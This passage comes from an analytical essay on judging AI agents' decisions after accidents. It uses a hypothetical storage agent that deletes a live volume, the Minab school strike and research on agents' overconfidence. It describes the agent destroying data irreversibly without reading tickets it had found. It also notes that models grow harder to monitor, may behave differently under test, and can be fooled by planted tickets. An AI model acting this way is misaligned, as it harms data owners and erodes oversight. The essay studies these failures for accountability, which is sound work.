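Suppose the agent in the storage example deletes the volume at 14:06 on a Tuesday, and the volume turns out to hold the data for a quarterly report. The reviewer might sort the evidence like this.

| Information | Available to the agent? |
|---|---|
| A log showing no activity on the volume for 80 days | Yes, the agent had read it |
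| A support ticket that names the volume as the source of the quarterly report | Yes, the agent could search the ticket system |
| The owner's answer | Yes, the agent could have asked for $20 |
| A finance spreadsheet that lists the volume | No, the agent could not open the finance team's files, although the deployer could have let it |
| The owner's complaint on Wednesday | No, it came after the deletion |

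The ticket is the item most likely to cause an argument. It counts as reasonably available because it was in the system on Tuesday and the agent could have read it. If an investigator finds it a week later, the company may say that it "came to light" after the event, but the date the investigator found it is irrelevant.

Step 3 needs a limit. The reviewer should ask whether the comparator, a competent person with the agent's data and speed, would have had a reason to look in a given place without already knowing what was there. Such a person would search the tickets for the volume's name, but would not read a chat about the office party where someone happened to mention the quarterly report. Ideally, whoever draws up this list does not yet know how the decision turned out.

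### How far back to look

American courts have faced the question of timing in cases about police force. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) began when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers arrived and handcuffed Graham, who suffered a broken foot and other injuries. His friend had explained about the insulin reaction, and when Graham had asked the officers to look in his wallet for a decal identifying him as a diabetic, one of them had told him to shut up.

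The US Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for how often officers have to decide in seconds. It left lower courts to apply this standard to Graham's case. The decal is a good example of reasonably available information, because Graham was already in handcuffs and the officers could have found it in a few seconds.

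Some lower courts later applied the test to only a very short period. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, a traffic officer in the Houston area, stopped Ashtian Barnes over toll violations linked to his rental car. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. About two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The federal appeals court considered only the "moment of threat", the two seconds when Felix was clinging to the moving car. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that courts must consider all the circumstances, with no fixed time limit, because earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones.

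Earlier events count as information, but the justices did not decide whether, or how much, an officer should be faulted for helping create the danger, as Felix did by jumping onto the car.

These rulings interpret the US Constitution and do not bind anyone reviewing an air strike or a deleted volume, but their reasoning applies well to both. A reviewer who looks only at 14:06 will see an agent with an 80-day log and no contrary evidence, while one who starts at 14:00 may see the agent ignore the tickets.

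A reviewer can sensibly start from when the decision-maker took on the task and could begin to gather information. For the agent, that is the start of Tuesday's session, and for the deployer, it is when the company began planning to use the agent. If a decision-maker caused its own time pressure, the reviewer can treat that as a separate decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 of the dead, including 123 children. In April the local prosecutor reduced Iran's count of the dead from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Early news stories carried a state media figure of 168 children and 14 teachers.

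The United States has not published its findings, so much of the public account rests on anonymous officials. Members of Congress said that a general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, submitted a first version of the investigation in April. They demanded its release in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had told staff to keep the report closed until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. It had still not appeared by early December.

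The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Using satellite images, the New York Times (2026) established that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the official target database, still classified the building as military. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cites two people who had heard the preliminary findings and said that Central Command then used outdated information to create the target coordinates.

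One analyst had apparently noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had connected the tool to the target database. This comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

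In July CNN reported that senior commanders had also received warnings. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who said that messages had told the commanders to recheck the old target intelligence. It also reports that analysts had not been able to update everything before the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", according to Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

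In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The American bombers over Belgrade in 1999 also hit the building they had aimed at, so accurate aim doesn't show what the planners knew.

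### Whether AI played a part

Within days of the strike, many people suspected that AI was involved. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven contained Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

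None of this establishes that Maven suggested the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, investigators were reportedly examining whether an AI-assisted mapping tool had contributed, although officials thought it unlikely. The Pentagon has not yet published its report, and AI's role in the choice of this building remains unproven.

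Maven's role may matter less to the question of what information was available than the publicity suggests. If Maven drew on the old database, it used the same wrong label as the officers. Just Security warns that such a system might have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence". A reviewer would therefore want to know whether the screen showed the entry's age. They would also ask whether the software's speed had left people less time to check each target, which would be a fault in how the command used it.

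### The officer, the command and the agency

In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, sets out questions for the inquiry that suit this stage of a review. He asks which sources the planners considered, which they left out and why, and whether any doubts reached the people who decided on the attack. He too rejects judging by hindsight, but adds that attackers are responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as they can beforehand.

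Anyone applying the test also has to establish when the decision was made. Survivors quoted by Airwars said the first two missiles hit less than a minute apart, but in other accounts the head teacher had time between them to move children to a prayer room and telephone parents. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. If the gap was under a minute, there was hardly time to do so, and the last real decision probably came before the first impact. Evidence about the school that reached the military after that decision is relevant only to how the military handled the aftermath. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that such evidence arrived almost immediately.

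The officer who turned the database entry into coordinates had the DIA's label to work from. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, after the fence went up, so a careful look at even these old images might have raised doubts. The officer could probably also have obtained a recent image or searched for the site online, where the school had been visible for years. Under American doctrine, according to Just Security, targeting officers should not accept an inherited label without validating it.

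The analyst's note was not available to the officer if they had no access to that tool, or no reason to know of it. A reviewer could leave the note out and still fault the officer for not looking at a current image. The officer's best defence is lack of time. Nobody has said publicly how many entries this officer had to process, but if it was hundreds a day, more of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload.

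The senior commanders may have known nothing about this building. But if CNN's sources are right, they knew that much of the target intelligence was years out of date. Even though that information wasn't specifically about a school, it should have made them trust every old label less.

A commander could answer that a general warning does not identify the wrong entries, and that the analysts could not recheck them all in time. That would be a good answer after a surprise attack, but Boothby points out that the first day of this war followed a long military build-up, which gave planners every opportunity to choose targets with care. The allowance in *Graham* for decisions made in seconds hardly applies to a fixed building on a list prepared in advance. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. According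 to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

On the reported facts, the command's decision is the hardest of the three to defend. That judgment depends heavily on the anonymous accounts of the warnings. If the warnings never reached the person who approved the strike, the reviewer would have to ask who stopped them.

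The Defense Intelligence Agency's part was to keep supplying an entry that nobody had corrected, not to decide on the attack, so the review of its conduct covers roughly a decade. During that time the playground was visible in commercial satellite images, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the database system. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that early in the inquiry, investigators did not know whether the agency already held newer information about the school. Even if the agency did not have that information, it could have obtained it.

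No agency can recheck every building in a country every month, but a reasonable one would at least show users how old each entry was and warn them about the oldest. CNN describes the warnings as being in the databases. If the DIA put them there, it did part of its job, and the commanders who bypassed them bear more of the responsibility.

### When one department knows what another does not

Each of these three can say that another was responsible. The officer relied on the agency, the agency assumed the command would verify the target, and the analyst had written the note. If the reviewer considers only what each person knew, a large organisation can have important information and still be excused for failing to use it.

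American courts have disagreed about whether a company knows everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who cashed several cheques at a time, each below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved, because otherwise a company could escape liability by dividing information among its departments. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a different appeals court would not let a jury combine what several innocent employees knew to find that the company had knowingly made false claims.

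The two concerns are easier to reconcile when the reviewer judges care rather than guilt. Pooled knowledge should count against the organisation if a reasonable organisation would have connected the pieces, but against an individual only if that person could have accessed it. The 2019 note described a change at a building in the military's own target database, and passing on such changes is one of the main reasons to have analysts. The US military as a whole should therefore answer for the note, even if the officer need not.

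The same reasoning counts against the deployer in the storage example, because it let the agent delete volumes without showing it the finance spreadsheet that listed the ones in use.

Companies that run several agents can easily recreate the problem. One agent may prepare the quarterly report from the volume while another decides whether to delete it. Even if both run on the same model, neither has access to the other's files or conversations unless somebody has connected them. The reviewer should no more assume that one agent knew what the other knew than they would with two colleagues in separate offices.

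### Facts buried in the training data

An AI model also has information from its training, when developers adjust it using huge quantities of text. Web pages about the school in Minab had been online for years, so some models could have been trained on them. If one of those models didn't mention the school when asked about the site, it is unclear whether the model "knew" about it.

A fact's presence in the training data is a poor test of whether it was reasonably available to a model, because a model can often produce a fact when asked one question and not another. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on celebrities and their parents. It could name a given celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

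A better test is to ask the same version of the model the plain question that the task raised, many times and without hints. For Minab that might be "What is at these coordinates?" If the model usually mentions a school, a competent operator or agent could have got the information with almost no effort, and it should count as available. If the model mentions the school only when the question names it, the information was not available in any useful sense. Models can also be mistaken or out of date about particular facts, so the deployer should treat such an answer as a reason to check further, not as a substitute for a current source.

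General professional knowledge is different, because an agent should apply it without being reminded. Any competent administrator knows that some data sits untouched between quarterly reports, so 80 days without activity is weak evidence that a volume is unused. A reviewer should not excuse an agent trusted with the same job for overlooking this.

### What the record should contain

A usable decision record lets someone outside the team carry out all four steps of the procedure. The storage agent's record might look like this.

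| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Full instructions; exact model version and settings; permission to read logs, search tickets, message staff and delete volumes |
| 14:01:12 | Requested the volume's activity log; received a log showing nothing for 80 days |
| 14:03:40 | Searched tickets for the volume's name; received a list of three tickets; opened none |
| 14:05:55 | Estimated a 95% chance that the volume was unused |
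| 14:06:10 | Deleted the volume |

The outcome of the review would probably depend on the entry at 14:03:40. The agent had found the relevant tickets and deleted the volume without reading them. A record of only the documents the agent opened would not show that it had found the tickets, so the record has to include search results as well.

The record should also contain copies of retrieved documents, because someone may later edit the linked pages. It should include the agent's permissions because companies often tighten them after an accident, and a reviewer who looks at the new settings may conclude that the agent could never have seen the tickets. The agent should write down its estimate before acting, since an estimate requested afterwards may be a rationalisation. The deployer should store all this where neither the agent nor the team responsible for it can alter the record.

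Outside reviewers also need access. After the Minab strike, investigators interviewed the service members involved, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the details, according to Cohen's sources. The sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

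The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it is an incomplete record. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text cannot yet make up for the missing reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence, as Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026).

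### Replaying the decision

With a good record, the reviewer can give the same model version the same inputs and see what it does. Most models generate text with some randomness, so one replay is weak evidence. If 97 of 100 replays end in deletion, the agent did what it usually does in this situation, whereas if only two do, the original decision was unusual for the model. Even if none do, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3%.

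The reviewer can also change one input, for example by adding the text of the unopened ticket, and rerun the case. If the agent now writes to the owner in nearly every run, its failure to read the ticket probably caused the deletion. If it still deletes the volume, reading the ticket would not have helped, and the developer should look at how the model weighs evidence.

A replay shows what the model tends to do, but not why it acted as it did on that Tuesday. It also cannot supply information that the original agent never requested. If the agent writes to the owner in a replay, the reviewer has to provide the reply because the record contains none. To find out what other searches would have returned, the reviewer needs a backup of the company's systems from the day of the deletion. The model may also behave differently if a detail such as a wrong date suggests a test.

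A model can make the same careless choice in every replay, so a consistent result does not show that the decision was reasonable. Replay also becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model version that made the decision, so a deployer that expects to investigate accidents should arrange access to that version in advance.

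## Whether the agent's uncertainty estimates could be relied on

Fifteen seconds before it deleted the volume, the storage agent recorded a 95% chance that the volume was unused. A reviewer should treat that estimate much as a commander would treat a report from an informant who is fairly sure a house is empty. The informant's confidence is useful only if he has usually been right when he was this confident.

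Suppose the company's records show 100 past cases in which the agent gave the same 95% estimate, and the volume turned out to be unused in 80 of them. If the 95% were accurate, the agent would make about five mistakes in 100 cases, and 20 would be extremely unlikely. Based on these cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, which is below the agent's estimate.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

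Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the estimates into bands, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap in each band between the average estimate and how often the event happened. Then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

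ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |average estimate − actual frequency|

All 100 of the storage agent's estimates are in one band, so its ECE is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here, it is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen unused volume a higher estimate than a randomly chosen volume in use, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

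The Brier score depends on both qualities. For each case, take the estimate, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all cases, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (estimate − outcome)²

The storage agent was off by 0.05 in 80 cases and by 0.95 in 20, for a score of (80 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025) ÷ 100 = 0.1825. If it had said 80% every time, it would have scored (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.16. No other fixed forecast would have scored better. When an event has probability p and the forecaster always says c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. The second term, the penalty for misstating the probability, is 0.15² = 0.0225 here, which is the difference between the two scores.

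If 80 of 100 volumes are unused, an agent that gives every volume an 80% chance of being unused is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which ones to delete. A better agent might say 90% for 80 of the volumes, 72 of which are unused, and 40% for the other 20, 8 of which are unused.

| Estimates for the same 100 volumes | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every volume | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1825 |
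| 80% for every volume | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 90% for 80 volumes, 40% for 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

### What the estimates have to show

An agent's estimates are a reasonable basis for action if they meet five conditions.

1. The agent made them before the outcome.
2. They are about the event that matters.
3. They are well calibrated near the level at which the agent may act, and in conditions like the case at hand.
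4. They separate good cases from bad ones.
5. Tests have shown that they change what the agent does.

A reviewer can consider the 100 cases only if they came before the deletion, because the condition about timing applies to the track record as well as to the estimate. But a company that never measured its agent cannot use its lack of figures as an excuse. If the reviewer runs the same model version on old cases today and finds the same overconfidence, the company could have found it too, so the information was available, as it was in the unopened support ticket.

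An agent's estimates are often about something other than the harm its action could cause. It may be right that a storage volume is unused, but deleting the volume could still harm someone, because it may hold the only copy of last year's accounts. This gap can be wider in war, where an agent may be 95% sure that an object is a missile launcher without knowing who is standing next to it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all the confidence bands, so it can be low even if the agent is poorly calibrated at the level where it is allowed to act. If the company lets the agent delete things only when it is at least 99% sure, the reviewer needs to know how often the agent is right when it is that sure, and excellent calibration between 40% and 70% doesn't show that.

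A replay with the ticket's text added can also test the last condition. If the estimate drops to 60% and the agent still deletes the volume, the estimate did not guide the decision, even if it was accurate.

Failing these conditions does not by itself make the deletion unreasonable. Human commanders seldom state a probability, and nobody checks their calibration. The reviewer should set the 95% aside and ask what a competent person would have concluded from an 80-day log with no activity. The company can't cite the 95% in the agent's defence. The blame may also fall mostly on the company. An agent usually has no access to its own track record, so it could not have known that it was right only 80% of the time when it said 95% unless the company had measured this and told it.

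### What an overall figure hides

A system's accuracy can vary greatly from one setting to another. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in a 2024 Bloomberg report, on Maven, the American targeting system whose role in the Minab strike remains unproven. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The military has since expanded and changed the system, so these figures do not describe Maven today.

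A system's overall accuracy does not show how accurate it will be in particular conditions. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time in clear weather and 25% of the time in fog. If 30% of its tests take place in fog, its overall accuracy is 60%, but it will be right only 25% of the time for a unit that uses it in fog all winter.

It is also hard to predict which conditions will reduce a system's accuracy. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of the Bloomberg report, Maven's training data was weighted towards deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments. Yet Airwars reports that its accuracy could fall below 30% in desert terrain too, such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, so "desert" was evidently too broad a category to predict how well Maven would perform.

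Low accuracy is less dangerous when the system's confidence falls with it, because the officer at the screen knows to look elsewhere. The Maven figures don't show whether that happened. Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental target-recognition program in a 2021 US Air Force test was right about 25% of the time but rated its own confidence at 90%. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, but a subtle change made its performance plummet. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

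The storage agent's record could hide the same problem. Suppose 85 of the 100 past volumes belonged to engineers, and 77 of those were unused. The other 15 belonged to the finance team, whose data sits idle between quarterly reports, and only 3 of those were unused. The agent's 95% is then slightly too high for engineering volumes, of which about 91% were unused, and far too high for finance volumes, of which only 20% were.

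A reviewer should divide the cases only into groups that a competent administrator would have thought of beforehand, and finance data is one. Otherwise, someone who knows which volume caused the trouble can keep splitting the cases until that volume belongs to a small group with a terrible record, such as finance volumes created in March by someone on leave.

### How many clean cases high confidence needs

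Suppose an agent has never been wrong when it was at least 99% sure. How much that proves depends on how many such cases there have been. If its true error rate in these cases is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound on e at the value where that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly e = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

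| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Supporting a claim of less than 1% error takes about 300 cases with no errors, or about 470 with one. A hundred clean deletions are not enough, because an agent that destroys a live volume in one of every 33 deletions would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that record.

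The cases have to be independent. If one script created 300 temporary volumes and the agent correctly recognised them all, the company has learned little more than it would have from one of them. The cases also have to be comparable, with the same kind of volume and preferably the same model, instructions and tools. If the company switches to a new model, it has not tested whether the old record carries over. Only cases in which the agent was at least 99% sure count towards the 300. If the agent is that sure about a third of the volumes it examines, the company needs about 900 in all.

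The company in the storage example can afford to test the agent's estimates. It can let the agent make them without deleting anything, then ask the owners whether each volume is in use. Three hundred answers at $20 each cost $6,000, less than a third of the loss from one wrong deletion. Few armies could assemble 300 comparable strikes in which someone later established who had been in the building, so a claim of 99% certainty that a building is empty of civilians will rarely have this kind of support.

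### Agents that assess their own code

Coding is a convenient field for testing how well an agent judges its own work, because automated tests show whether a program does what it should. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to existing software, to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models around the end of 2025. A second agent running on the same model then read the proposed change, explored the code and, without being able to run the tests, estimated the chance that the change was correct.

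In a variant, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after an ordinary review | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | About 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | About 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | About 47% |

Looking for bugs helped every model, but all of them remained overconfident. In one task, a change failed to make a library catalogue display a new kind of identifier as intended. The ordinary reviewer had found the added line plausible and given the change an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer had followed the code further, found that a later step would drop the identifier, and given the change a 25% chance.

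For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction mostly lowered the agent's estimates whether or not the change worked. They fell by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 points for changes that did not. Kaddour and colleagues got a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30 by applying a simple statistical correction to the original estimates. With the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad changes than for good ones, so the search seems to have turned up real information, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

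The weak discrimination is a bigger problem for a deployer than the overconfidence. In the ordinary review, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, hardly better than guessing. A company can correct for an agent that always estimates 73% when the true rate is 35%. But the corrected estimates will be close to 35% for nearly every change, so the company still won't know which ones to accept.

An agent's growing doubt during a task isn't necessarily a useful warning. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters. The later figure was below its actual success rate, and the estimates fell slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed.

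Asking several models may not make the estimates more reliable. Before any work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. So a reviewer should give little weight to three agents all approving a deletion.

These results may not generalise far. SWE-bench Pro is hard by design, and an agent that always predicts a 75% chance of success would look well calibrated on tasks easy enough for it to succeed that often. The sample was also small, with only 22 successes for Gemini. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and a deployer using one should measure its calibration rather than assume that the fault remains or has gone.

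### Correcting the estimates and training better ones

A deployer can estimate an agent's confidence from how it behaved instead of asking it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) did this with agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several open models, all from 2025 or earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The researchers collected these probabilities over the whole task and reduced them to 48 measurements, such as how unsteady the model was in its opening step and whether its confidence rose or fell during the task. They then used past tasks to train a simple statistical model to recognize which patterns went with success.

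On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions, the new method reduced the ECE of the agent's stated confidence from 0.656 to 0.031. But AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The method had probably learned mainly how rarely the agent succeeds on that exam, which is useful but does little to identify which answers are right. Another AI model did most of the marking. It agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so differences of a few points in calibration may partly reflect marking errors.

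Its performance on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to a reviewer. When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on one set of factual questions and used it on a similar set, it worked about as well as if they had trained it on the second set. When they trained it on multiple-choice questions and used it on Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE went back up to about 0.5. Training on seven varied sets gave an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks not used in training. That was the best calibration of any method they tried on GAIA, but an average gap of 12 points is far too large to distinguish 99% confidence from 95%.

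Another approach is to train the agent itself to predict whether it will succeed. Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) notes that earlier methods rewarded an agent for being right about its current answer or step. He instead used a version of the Brier score to reward it for accurately predicting whether the whole task would succeed. His main agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, which he trained on simulated household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based environment.

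ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.250 to around 0.05. Hathidara himself explains that these numbers look better than they are. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to a successful attempt, so an agent that always estimated a 5.7% chance of success would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054. The trained agent's Brier score was between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version of the reward.

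Discrimination improved somewhat, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts in three environments, it rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three environments, so part of this gain may come from detecting that an attempt has run long.

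When Hathidara separated the sources of the gain on ALFWorld, he found that the agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In another text game, TextWorld, it did get better at telling attempts apart in the opening steps. A deployer can keep the agent away from unsuitable work if it recognises which tasks it will fail. But a reviewer usually wants it to tell good attempts from bad ones, because the complaint is about what the agent did on one occasion.

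The training also left the agent's success rate on ALFWorld unchanged, at about 20%. The better estimates would help only if something acted on them, for example by handing the least promising tasks to a person. The agent also remained overconfident in its very highest estimates, the ones an agent would cite when it deletes something without asking, so Hathidara still advises against trusting those.

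### Forecasting world events

AI systems are much better at predicting events in the wider world. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different benchmark, which compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

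The age of the models doesn't explain the overconfidence of coding agents very well, because models of roughly the same age did well at forecasting and badly at predicting their own coding success. In a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, the bots came within 1.25 points of the professionals. Metaculus reports that the winning bot used GPT-5 for some of its research, and that the best of the platform's own bots ran on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2-Codex, from the same family, overestimated its coding success by 38 points.

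Part of the reason is that the questions differ. A typical tournament question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The forecaster could start from past figures and analysts' published predictions, and had no influence on the result. An agent that judges its own work has to look for mistakes it has just failed to notice. It would have fixed any bug it saw, so the bugs that remain tend to be the ones it is bad at seeing.

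That can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the coding models were also overconfident before they started work. They may have had a poor sense of how often agents like them succeed. Favouritism towards their own work was not the main cause either. In a small test, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated its own 19 points lower than GPT-5.2-Codex's, and both models were overconfident about both sets of changes.

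The bots also have more help than a storage agent. The team's forecast combines ten systems, which the organisers choose by their results on other questions, and many bots make several attempts and search the news. Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe how the answer could be no, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. A storage agent doing a routine clean-up normally makes one estimate, without such a prompt. A deployer could add some of these aids, and the bug-hunting results suggest this would be worth trying. But a vendor's claim that its model forecasts as well as professionals is not evidence about how often the agent misjudges a volume.

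### Rare events, changed conditions and deception

Some failures are too rare to measure by testing. To show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, a company would need about 30,000 cases without one. The Brier score also barely distinguishes good estimates of rare events from bad ones. Suppose a disaster happens once in 1,000 cases. An agent that always puts the chance at zero scores 0.001, and one that correctly says 0.1% scores 0.000999. The difference is one millionth, although the first agent has ruled out something that will eventually happen. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what occurred, would give the first agent an infinite penalty once the disaster happened, but it doesn't make up for having too few cases. When the claimed risk is far below anything the company could have tested, the reviewer should give the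 number little weight and look instead at what the company did to limit the damage.

Changed conditions are a problem even for an agent with an excellent record. The 300 clean cases reflect the company as it was when the agent handled them. If the finance team moves its archive onto the storage system the following month, the record no longer covers the volumes the agent will encounter. The agent may not notice, and its confidence may stay the same, as the Air Force program's did. It is reasonable to expect the deployer to repeat the tests after a change it knows about, but the old record remains a fair defence if nobody could have known about the change.

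Opponents who try to deceive the system pose a different problem, because they choose the cases. A system that is right 95% of the time on ordinary images may be wrong nearly every time if the enemy has worked out what confuses it. The errors also stop being independent, since a trick that works once will probably work again. Airwars lists decoys among the things known to hinder Maven, along with snow and dense foliage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in the Air Force Times article that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. A hidden target usually results in a missed strike, but a decoy placed near houses could lead to civilian deaths.

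The civilian equivalent is someone who plants false information for the agent to find. A disgruntled employee who wants the quarterly data deleted might open a ticket saying the volume is obsolete and safe to delete. Three hundred cases in which everyone told the truth don't show how the agent would handle that ticket. The company would have to hire people to try to fool the agent, and even then it would learn only how the agent handles the tricks those people thought of.

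The agent's mistake was reasonable if the ticket would have fooled a competent administrator with the same data. But if the ticket came from an account with no connection to the volume, the agent should have noticed. The deployer has a weaker excuse when deception is common where it sends the agent. For example, an army that faces an enemy known for its decoys can't rely on accuracy figures from a test range without decoys.

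## How sure the agent had to be before acting

The storage agent was 95% sure that the volume was unused, although its track record suggested that 80% would have been more accurate. The reviewer has to decide whether either figure was high enough. Military lawyers have argued for decades about how sure a commander must be before acting, usually in cases where it was unclear whether a person or building was a lawful target, and no treaty sets a percentage.

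### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must consider a person a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that the enemy is not.

Neither article specifies how much doubt it takes. The slightest doubt can hardly be enough, because soldiers nearly always have some. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that a ban on attacking in the face of any doubt would contradict long-standing state practice. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed a more definite test, under which a person would count as a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that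 he was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected it and left the amount of doubt unspecified.

Governments and experts have since described the standard in words, several of which Schmitt and Schauss collect.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| British military manual | Only "substantial doubt" protects the target, and the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops |
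| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Doubt about a person that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire |
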